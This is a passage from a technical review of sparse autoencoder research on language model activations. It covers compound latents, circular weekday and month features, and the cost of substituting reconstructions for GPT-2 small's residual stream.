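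Some successful edits make sense, such as using the part for French cities to move Tokyo to Europe. But a part labelled as "-us" endings can move Tokyo to France, even though "Paris" doesn't end in "-us". Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this. Either the label is wrong or the part does more than its label describes.

Leask and colleagues did not claim to have found the true units of the model's computation, and they said it would not surprise them if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary dictionary of the same size. All the main results come from one meta-autoencoder, trained on one dictionary at one point in one small model. They add that they did not study very large dictionaries and that their methods do not identify indivisible units or the right dictionary size for a given task.

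### Dictionaries designed to avoid compounds

If pressure for sparsity causes compound latents, a different training loss might prevent them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside each other like Russian dolls. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2,$$

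where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ ranged from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every activation without help from the rest, which pushes them towards broad features. Suppose one of them responds to female names and words. If it stopped responding to "Lily" because a later latent covers that name, the reconstruction from the first 2,048 would get worse. Exactly this gap appeared in ordinary dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories, but not in a Matryoshka dictionary.

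On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK one. The Matryoshka dictionary explained slightly less variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues also used meta-autoencoders to measure how much latents have in common. The meta-autoencoders explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions in the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% in the Matryoshka one, presumably also for Gemma-2-2B. The nested loss therefore removes some of the shared structure but leaves much of it, as expected if related features have similar directions in the model itself.

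*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains the meta-autoencoder alongside the main dictionary, whose loss includes a penalty for directions that the meta-autoencoder can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this replaced one latent for "too" with two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The average correlation between latents' activity fell by 7.5%, and the mean score on a test of automatic labels rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance. However, only 51.6% of the matched latents scored higher than before, and the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The strongest penalty made the latents more correlated. Levinson suggests that it forces directions apart even when the data give them a reason to be similar. Results for Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction, but those dictionaries had not finished training.

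Other researchers use the cosine similarity between decoder directions instead of a meta-autoencoder. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) trains dictionaries to keep this similarity low. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a high average similarity as a sign of compound latents, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends the measure for detecting redundant latents. Cosine similarity takes less compute than a meta-autoencoder, but it also can't distinguish latents that share a part from latents that merely have similar directions.

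### Could larger dictionaries contain the simpler units?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that small dictionaries contain compounds that sufficiently large dictionaries separate. This is almost the opposite of what Leask and colleagues argue. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed features, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common.

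They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger one. A latent for texts with a certain initial "a" became less reliable in medium-sized dictionaries, where narrower latents such as "ab" and "ap" activated instead, but it recovered in the largest. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary.

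Peng and colleagues stress that this works only if the dictionary allows enough active latents. They increased the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the temporary loss of the "a" latent no longer occurred. By contrast, L0 hardly changes with size among the larger GPT-2 small dictionaries. The Einstein latent may therefore be a compound because too few latents were active on each token, rather than because the dictionary was too large. Peng and colleagues have not tested their theory on a residual stream. A direct test would be to train a large GPT-2 small dictionary with a higher L0 and run a meta-autoencoder on it.

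## Clusters, circles and co-occurring latents

Some researchers have used meta-autoencoders to look for parts inside a single latent, while others have looked for groups of latents that together describe one thing. Each latent writes a single direction, so a dictionary suits features that vary only in strength, but some features may need more than one number to describe them. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, with Sunday next to Monday.

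Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched Bloom's layer-7 dictionary for features of this kind. The linear representation hypothesis usually holds that a model represents each feature along one direction and that an activation is a sparse sum of such features. They were questioning the first of these claims.

### When a feature needs more than one dimension

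Engels and colleagues define a feature of dimension $d$ as a function that assigns $d$ numbers to each input on which it is active. This definition alone is too generous, because anyone could pair two unrelated one-dimensional features and call the result two-dimensional. They therefore call a feature $f$ reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split it into two parts,

$$R f + c = (a, b),$$

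that are either independent or a mixture. In the independent case, knowing $a$ tells you nothing about $b$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place. In a mixture, $b$ is zero for some of the inputs, and the rest lie elsewhere. Dog breeds are a mixture if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one breed at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

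Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a; b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing one part reveals about the other. It is zero if the parts are independent. For two-dimensional data, they try 1,000 rotation angles and take the lowest value. The mixture index is

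$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]} \right),$$

which is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow straight band. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the band reaches a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line.

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, and a circle has both. Its separability index is high because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle narrows the other down to two values. Its mixture index is low because, if the points cover the circle evenly, no band holds more than about 22% of them. By contrast, two equally common one-dimensional features that are never active together form two lines, and a band along either line holds at least half the points.

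### Three circles in the layer-7 dictionary

An autoencoder could rebuild a circle with only two latents, but both would have to be active on nearly every point. The sparsity penalty favours more latents that each cover a short arc, so that fewer are active at once. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten latents on points from a circle, the ten decoder directions spread out around it. Neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so clustering by decoder direction should group them.

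They used spectral clustering to sort the roughly 25,000 directions of the layer-7 dictionary into 1,000 clusters. This method treats the directions as a network, with stronger links between more similar directions, and cuts it where the links are weak. Two dissimilar directions can share a cluster if a chain of intermediate ones connects them, as on a circle.

For each cluster, they ran text through the model and rebuilt the activations with every latent outside the cluster set to zero. They ignored tokens that activated none of the cluster's latents. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most, and plotted the first four components.

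Engels and colleagues looked at plots of about 500 of the 1,000 clusters. The most interesting showed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component measures how strongly the cluster is active. The size of the circle changes with that strength, so the overall shape is closer to a cone.

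They also scored all 1,000 clusters by multiplying $S$ by $1 - M_\epsilon$, using averages over several pairs of components. The weekday cluster came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining the two indices put them 8th, 12th and 105th. They had already picked these clusters by eye for their circular appearance, so the rankings mainly confirm that the indices can detect a circle.

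The other high-scoring clusters are harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues did not know why they had found so few interpretable multidimensional features. They may have failed to recognize some, the clustering may have missed some, others may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

Dalili and Mahdavi also clustered the directions of a published GPT-2 dictionary and found that latents in the same cluster overlap considerably. For every cluster with more than three latents, they counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among its directions. The median was 2.18 latents per component, compared with about 1.25 for a large cluster of perpendicular directions. Some overlap is inevitable because the method groups directions by similarity, but the result suggests that many latents share a smaller space with their neighbours.

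### Tests of whether models use the circles

To find out whether a model uses such a circle, Engels and colleagues gave it prompts that involve moving around the circle, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many prompts each model answered correctly.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
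| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task. It scores about as well as random guessing, which would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right. Engels and colleagues therefore ran their causal tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B instead.

In those two models, they trained a linear map from the activation at the weekday or month to a point on a circle. They then moved the point to where a different day or month would be and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day or month.

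They also intervened on the plane that clustering had found in a Mistral dictionary for layer 8. This shifted the logit difference to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations (lower means a stronger effect). At layer 6, the plane from the dictionary still gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect (0.03). So clustering latents found something that Mistral uses. This makes the circles in GPT-2 small more interesting, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses them.

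### A continuous ring or seven separate states

A circle suggests that the points between two weekdays mean something too, perhaps the time of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral. Adding "very early" before "on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, Not a Ring*, 2026) tested this interpretation on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They averaged the activations for each weekday and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the layer 2 activation at the weekday token around this curve and measured how strongly a late layer responded to small changes.

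Earlier studies had found that models respond little to small changes near the activations that normally occur and more strongly elsewhere. On the ring, the response was weakest at the seven weekdays. If the whole ring were meaningful, the response should be about equally weak all the way round. The table shows the ratio of the response between weekdays to the response at them, so 1 means no difference.

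| Direction of the small change | Llama | Mistral | GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| all directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Gupta and colleagues then looked in Llama for anything that might fill the gaps between weekdays. Clock times shifted a weekday's position in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours. They also derived a direction outside the ring from early and late times, and an equally large move along it changed the prediction by one to two hours.

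Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce points in the gaps between days either. The activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the day became less certain. In ordinary web text, points for the same weekday were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues then removed the shift that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike, which eliminated most of the scatter and left seven distinct groups.

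They accept that the days form a circle and dispute only that the space between the days means anything. They also caution that researchers do not yet know what causes the regions of weak response, or whether these regions reliably mark activations that normally occur.

Gupta and colleagues did not test GPT-2 small. Their evidence is weakest in GPT-2 XL, the closest relative they tested, which has about twelve times as many parameters. The effect there was small and appeared only along the ring. However, the plots of GPT-2 small by Engels and colleagues show the weekdays at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with nothing between the corners. Separate states would fit those plots at least as well as a continuous ring, but the plots don't show how the model would respond to an activation placed in a gap.

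The mixture index can't settle this, because a feature can score well as irreducible without being continuous. If seven equally common days form tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon, the best band passes through two corners and holds 2/7 of the points, or 29%, which is not far from the 22% for an evenly covered circle. Taken literally, the definition would even make seven exact points reducible, because a line through two of them separates those two days from the rest.

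### Whether dictionaries capture a shape or tile it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways a dictionary could represent a curved shape, or manifold. The dictionary captures the shape if a small fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it, and tiles the shape if different latents cover different parts.

They first trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the shapes broke into separate pieces. With more, many overlapping latents were active at each point and no compact group accounted for the whole shape, a pattern they call dilution.

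They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding shapes such as the weekdays or the range of temperatures took many more latents than the shapes have dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. One of these latents alone would give little idea that the model arranges years in order.

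Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also helps explain why dictionaries differ between training runs. A circle has no natural dividing points, so two runs can divide it differently and reconstruct it equally well. This would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that subspaces in GPT-2 small recur even when individual latents don't. But Bhalla and colleagues tested only artificial data and Llama, so they didn't show that unstable latents in GPT-2 small are tiles of such shapes.

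Dalili and Mahdavi derive a lower bound on the number of tiles. Suppose a feature fills part of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, and the dictionary can use at most $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k < d$. To rebuild every point with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

$$C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one latent active at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number. If activations can be negative, it takes 16 directions to get within 10% of the radius everywhere and 32 to get within 5%. If two latents can be active together, two perpendicular directions rebuild the circle exactly.

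### Autoencoders with groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi designed their groups of six directions, which lowered absorption, to avoid this kind of tiling. They trained their main version for GPT-2 small, which has 4,096 groups, on the residual stream just before layer 7, the same point used for the dictionary with the circles. On each token, the encoder gives every group a vector of six numbers, and only the 20 groups with the largest vectors stay active. A further penalty encourages a group to use fewer than six dimensions when fewer are enough.

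The table compares it with a BatchTopK autoencoder that has the same total number of directions and the same number active. For the prediction test, Dalili and Mahdavi chose latents or groups that detect a family of words, such as the weekdays. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations which word in the family was present.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Groups of six |
| --- | --- | --- |
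| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Predicting the family member, up to 6 directions | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting the family member, up to 24 directions | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Test of automatic labels | 87.7% | 83.2% |

The prediction test favours the groups, however. To qualify, a latent or group had to be active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to "Monday" would normally fail, although it would be very useful for telling Monday from Tuesday. The test therefore shows that a group can represent a whole family, but it probably understates how much information an ordinary dictionary contains about the individual members.

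In GPT-2 small, group 1,473 responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each category occupies its own region of the group's six-dimensional space. In Mistral, a single group contained all twelve months in a ring. This design may explain the lower score for automatic labels, since one short description has to cover everything a group responds to. Dalili and Mahdavi add that finding the right space doesn't identify which directions within it are meaningful, and they still often had to inspect the groups by hand.

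### Latents that are active together

Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar decoder directions can be a poor sign that latents belong together, because latents that jointly capture a shape may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that cover distant parts of a shape need not point the same way. They compared five measures on nine Llama latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three sets, whereas measures based on which latents are active together did much better. The test was small, and cosine similarity did find the weekdays in GPT-2 small, but it could have missed other groups there.

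Counting how often two latents are active together isn't enough either, since a latent that is active on most tokens will coincide with almost everything. One of the better measures in the comparison corrects for this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The number $h_i$ accounts for how common latent $i$ is, and $J_{ij}$ accounts for any direct link between latents $i$ and $j$. A positive $J_{ij}$ means the two tend to be active together, as when a fixed group of latents captures a shape. A strongly negative $J_{ij}$ means they exclude each other, as tiles for different weekdays would.

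*Compositionality and Ambiguity: Latent Co-occurrence and Interpretable Subspaces*, a December 2024 post by Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Bloom, studies latents that are active together in GPT-2 small. This may happen because each latent contributes part of a meaning (compositionality), or because the text has several possible readings and latents for different readings are active at once (ambiguity). In the first case, one would need the whole group to understand what the model represents, while in the second, each latent could have a clear meaning of its own.

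One group of latents, from the 24,576-latent layer-8 dictionary in Bloom's feature-splitting release, seems to encode jointly how far along a web address a token is. Clarke hoped the pattern of links between latents would show which explanation applies, with a central latent linked to several others when they combine to form a meaning. The web-address group looks like a combination but doesn't have that pattern, and Clarke had not yet worked out how reliable such patterns are.

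Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, also use co-occurrence graphs, but theirs link tokens rather than latents. They studied 2,048 latents from Bloom's layer-6 dictionary on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including code, web addresses and passages in several languages. For each latent, they took the 30 tokens that appear most often near its strong activations and linked those that appear near each other at least three times. They then grouped the latents into ten clusters by how similar their graphs were.

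To judge the clusters, they labelled each latent by whether its tokens consist mostly of letters, digits or symbols, with spaces and digits also counted as symbols. Purity is the share of latents that have the most common label in their cluster.

| Basis for clustering | Overall purity | Purity of clusters dominated by letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder cosine similarity | 0.754 | no such cluster |
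| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The graphs gave one cluster dominated by letters, whereas decoder directions gave none. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present this as their main result, but it is modest, because barely half the latents in that cluster are labelled as letters. The overall purity for decoder directions was 0.754, no better than putting all the latents in a single cluster. When symbols dominate every cluster, purity equals the share of latents labelled as symbols. The graphs improved on this by only 0.006, and plain token counts did far better than either.

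When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues removed the links from the graphs, the cluster of letters disappeared, so the links make some difference. But the labels the researchers gave describe only the kinds of characters near a latent's activations. They do not claim to have explained what individual latents do, and they describe the graphs as a complement to token counts.

### What geometry alone can show

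Gupta and colleagues checked, without using a dictionary, whether models arrange weekdays in order. For every ring they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven weekday averages went through the days in calendar order. There are 360 possible routes, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The check included GPT-2 XL, which makes it more plausible that the order in GPT-2 small also comes from the model and not from the way its dictionary was clustered.

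The order may still have no function. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which regularities in the training text produce similar shapes. They also cite one in which a model represents cyclic concepts in a circle but doesn't use the circle for calculations. GPT-2 small could be another example, since it has circles for weekdays and months but does no better than chance at counting through them.

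An easier task might show whether GPT-2 small uses these circles for anything else. Dalili and Mahdavi tested their groups in Mistral with prompts that require only copying, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the part of the activation in the weekday group's space lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. GPT-2 small can probably copy a weekday too, so researchers could move its activation from Monday to Tuesday within the plane of the circle and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that later layers use the plane to identify the day, but not that the model uses the fact that Tuesday is next to Monday.

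## What happens when reconstructions replace real activations

If a dictionary captures everything GPT-2 small uses at some layer, the model should work just as well on the dictionary's reconstructions as on its own activations. A substitution test checks this by replacing the residual stream $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at every token position. Any change in the output must come from the reconstruction error, because nothing else differs.

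### What the rise in loss means

Replacing real activations with res-jb reconstructions raises the cross-entropy loss from 3.3 to between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on the layer. A rise of $\Delta$ multiplies the typical probability of the correct next token by $e^{-\Delta}$. Replacing activations at layer 8 lowers that probability from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 32. Layer 11 is the worst case, where it falls to 1 in 36.

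Others have measured similar figures. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports an L0 of 51 and a rise in loss of 0.142 for Bloom's layer-6 dictionary, almost the same as his own table implies. It also reports 98.6% loss recovered, a measure that Gao and colleagues advise against using for the residual stream. Together, the 0.142 and the 98.6% imply that removing the activation entirely raises the loss by about 10, so a dictionary could raise the loss by more than three times as much as Bloom's and still score 95%.

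### The argument over whether the rise matters

In the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one reader noted that a loss difference of 0.3 on another collection of texts, the Pile, roughly separates the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. By that measure, replacing a single layer's activations would undo the benefit of making a model seven times larger. Another commenter replied that the two losses can't be compared directly, because the texts and tokenizers differ and there is no smaller GPT-2 for comparison, but guessed that something similar was true. Bloom conceded that his scores were good only compared with his previous ones. He likened the problem to DNA sequencing, where one or two wrong letters can make a gene useless.

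The first reader also noted that Bloom had tested one dictionary at a time. If all twelve were in place and their errors simply added up, the loss would rise by roughly 1.7, the sum of the rises in Bloom's table. That would bring the loss to about 5 and the typical probability to about 1 in 150. The actual loss could be lower if the dictionaries all miss the same information, or higher if later layers amplify earlier errors.

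In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) replaced the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction, then applied a later layer's dictionary to the resulting activations. The later dictionary usually used more latents than normal, and after substitutions in early layers it also tended to reconstruct the activations less accurately. Layer 9's dictionary performed badly whichever earlier layer they had replaced. The errors therefore carry forward, but this experiment doesn't show the loss with several dictionaries in place at once.

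The participants also disagreed about whether a dictionary needs to reconstruct everything well. One argued that explaining a narrow task, or monitoring a model for lies, doesn't require a low loss on all text. The first reader answered that almost any method reconstructs perfectly on a narrow enough set of texts. For a single token, one could call the whole activation vector at each layer "the feature" and describe the model as turning one feature into the next, but that description would be useless for any new prompt. A model also can't have a separate algorithm for each of a million tasks, so an account that works only task by task has probably missed the general algorithms the model does use.

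The reply was that large models may well rely on a huge number of simple heuristics, and that some narrow explanations generalize. For instance, Wang and colleagues had used the circuit for indirect object identification to find sentences on which GPT-2 small fails. The single-token argument also applies poorly to res-jb, because Bloom trained it on ordinary web text rather than on prompts from a single task. It is a stronger objection to dictionaries trained on the task they are supposed to explain.

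Even on a narrow task, it is hard to predict how good a reconstruction has to be. One participant kept only the $k$ most active latents and checked where an attention head in the next layer attended. Three latents were enough for the head to attend to "Mary" and not "John", but it took more when the other name was "Martha". A reconstruction that is adequate for one set of name prompts may therefore be too coarse for another, so researchers need to check it on the prompts they use.

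### Longer texts and two reading tests

Anders and Bloom tested res-jb on texts longer than its training contexts by running 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through the model in contexts of 1,024 tokens. Reconstruction error, L0 and the model's loss stayed reasonable up to position 128, then rose sharply. The autoencoders were using more latents but reconstructing the activations less accurately. Layers 1 to 4 deteriorated most, while the last layer's dictionary worked reasonably well until about position 200. The activation vectors were slightly shorter at late positions, so an increase in their length can't be the cause.

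Unfamiliar position embeddings are the obvious explanation for layer 0, whose dictionary takes only embeddings as input. Anders was less convinced that they explain the later layers, where the activations are about ten times as large and the original position embedding is a small part of the total. The first layer could write position into the residual stream again at a larger scale, as it seems to do with token identity, but Anders and Bloom didn't test this.

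Two reading tests, with 1,000 questions from each, gave opposite patterns across layers. In Lambada, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 small normally gets 26.6% right, and substitution did little harm in early layers but clearly lowered accuracy in late ones. In the Children's Book Test, the model has to fill in a missing noun after 20 sentences of context, which is usually well beyond 128 tokens. Normal accuracy was 41.9%. Substitution in early layers reduced it to about zero, while substitution in late layers preserved about two thirds of it. Whether the early or the late dictionaries of res-jb look better therefore depends on the length of the text.

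Average loss is also an imperfect guide to task performance. On Lambada, replacing the activations at layer 10 or at layer 11 gave about the same loss, but the model answered fewer questions correctly with the layer 11 replacement.

### Random errors of the same size

Some damage is inevitable with any error, so the rise in loss needs something to compare it with. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, asked whether the reconstruction does more harm than a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. For each token, he drew a random $x_\epsilon$ with

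$$\lVert x - x_\epsilon \rVert = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$$

and measured how far each substitution changed the model's predictions. His main measure was the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the unmodified model gives to token $t$ and $q_t$ is the probability after the substitution. It is zero if the predictions are identical. Unlike the loss, it also registers changes to tokens other than the correct one.

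Gurnee used res-jb on 2 million tokens, in texts of 128 tokens so that the context-length problem didn't arise. The table summarizes the substitutions.

| What replaces the activation | Effect on the predictions |
| --- | --- |
| the reconstruction | 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of a random vector at the same distance, depending on the layer |
| the reconstruction, rescaled to the original length | slightly larger still |
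| a random vector with the same cosine similarity to the original | about the same as a random vector at the same distance |
| the original, rescaled to the reconstruction's length | almost none |

The L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short, but the last row shows that shortening the original activation by the same amount has little effect, so the harm comes from the direction of the error. The loss followed a similar pattern, rising two to four times as much with the reconstruction as with the random vector. The whole distribution had shifted, so the average was not the result of a few extreme tokens.

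Reconstruction errors at different positions might also reinforce each other, whereas independent random errors would not. To check, Gurnee replaced only the activation at position 32 and looked at the predictions there and at the next 16 positions. The effects were smaller, but the reconstruction's effect was still more than twice the random vector's at positions 32 and 33, with one exception at layer 11. For the attention-output dictionaries, the ratio of the two effects was only 0.9 to 1.7, which is less surprising because replacing one layer's attention output leaves the rest of the stream intact.

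Gurnee couldn't identify which kinds of tokens produce large gaps. Rare tokens did no worse than common ones on average. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at another, which suggests that the dictionaries perform poorly on the same passages. If they also lose the same information there, the combined loss from using all twelve would be less than the sum of their separate losses.

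### Was the comparison fair?

One commenter on Gurnee's post argued that the result might count in the dictionaries' favour. Later layers use particular directions in the stream and may ignore small components along them as noise. In 768 dimensions, a random error typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 1/28 of its length, along any one of them. If a dictionary has the right directions but gets their activations slightly wrong, its error will lie along directions that the model uses and do far more harm. Gurnee replied that nearly every reconstruction should then be worse than almost any random vector. He compared the reconstructions of individual tokens with 500 random vectors each and found that many were about average and many others were very bad.

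Gurnee had suggested a simpler problem with the baseline. If real activations vary in only half of the dimensions and the model ignores the rest, a random error has half of its squared length in dimensions that don't matter. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so this alone would halve the KL divergence that the random error causes.

Later work therefore used random errors that resemble real variation. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moved the original activation towards them. But a step from $x$ towards another vector $y$ has the direction $y - x$, so it also removes some of the original activation, which is harmful in itself. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) avoided this by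 using the difference between two other activations, $y_1 - y_2$, as the direction of the error. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a sum of features.

With this baseline, the gap mostly closed. At layer 6, the reconstructions did about as much harm as errors of the same size in the new random directions, and it made little difference whether $y_1$ and $y_2$ were real or generated. At other layers, the match between the reconstructions and the random errors varied considerably. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) describe the effect as disappearing, which is slightly too strong given the variation across layers.

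Gurnee's measurements still stand, but "pathological" no longer seems the right word for the errors, which are about as harmful as ordinary variation of the same size. That is still not a good result for a dictionary, because an autoencoder that left out only what the model doesn't use would make much less harmful errors.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of latents and found that real activations behave differently from these "bags of SAE latents". Around a real activation there is a plateau where small changes barely affect the output. Artificial activations behaved more like real ones when they reproduced statistical and geometric properties of the latents, but they still had no such plateau. So there must be rules governing which latents are active, and how strongly, that a list of directions doesn't include.

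### Training on the model's output

Ordinary training penalizes all errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect the model. Braun and colleagues changed this with end-to-end training. They keep GPT-2 small fixed and adjust the autoencoder to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert f(x) \rVert_1,$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's predictions without and with the substitution. The second term is the usual L1 penalty, and the activation itself no longer has to be reconstructed at all.

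This creates a risk that the reconstruction leads to the right prediction by a route the model doesn't normally take. A second version therefore adds a penalty for changes to the activations in later layers,

$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2,$$

where $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the substitution at layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The table compares dictionaries that raise the loss by similar amounts.

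| Layer | Ordinary training | End-to-end | End-to-end with later layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | L0 73.5, loss +0.016 | L0 33.4, loss +0.020 | L0 36.2, loss +0.015 |
| 6 | L0 69.4, loss +0.144 | L0 27.5, loss +0.145 | L0 36.8, loss +0.124 |
| 10 | L0 162.7, loss +0.122 | L0 62.3, loss +0.131 | L0 70.2, loss +0.144 |

For the same increase in loss, both new versions need at most about half as many active latents as ordinary training. At the same L0, they raise the loss by less than 45% as much. The ordinary version didn't catch up when given a larger dictionary or twice the training data, but end-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long. At a similar L0, automatic labels scored about the same for ordinary dictionaries and the version with later layers, so the gain doesn't seem to make the latents harder to interpret.

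At layer 6, reconstructions from the plain end-to-end version averaged only 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for ordinary training. The model can still use these shorter vectors because it rescales the stream before each component reads it, but the activations in later layers were far from their normal values. Two training runs with different seeds also learned quite different latents. Training the autoencoder to match later-layer activations as well largely fixed both problems, so that version is better for studying what GPT-2 small itself does.

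As expected, training on the model's predictions improves a measure based on those predictions. More interestingly, ordinary dictionaries contain latents that the model doesn't need. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a cluster with 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and only two from the version trained with later layers. All of them point away from the direction along which activations vary most, which is almost exactly the direction of the huge activation at the first token.

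At other positions, the ordinary dictionary reproduces the component along this direction faithfully, but the new one's reconstructed component has a correlation of only 0.262 with the original. To test whether this matters, Braun and colleagues replaced the component at every position after the first with its value from a different text. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. Hundreds of latents in an ordinary dictionary can thus help to describe variation that barely affects GPT-2 small's output. Some of these latents are individually interpretable, so a latent with a readable dashboard may still be one of them.

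Ordinary training may also produce separate latents for distinctions that don't affect the model's output. In one region at layer 6, the ordinary dictionary has separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the latents from end-to-end training respond to "by" or "from" in many contexts. This fits the feature splitting seen in larger dictionaries, though it is only one example.

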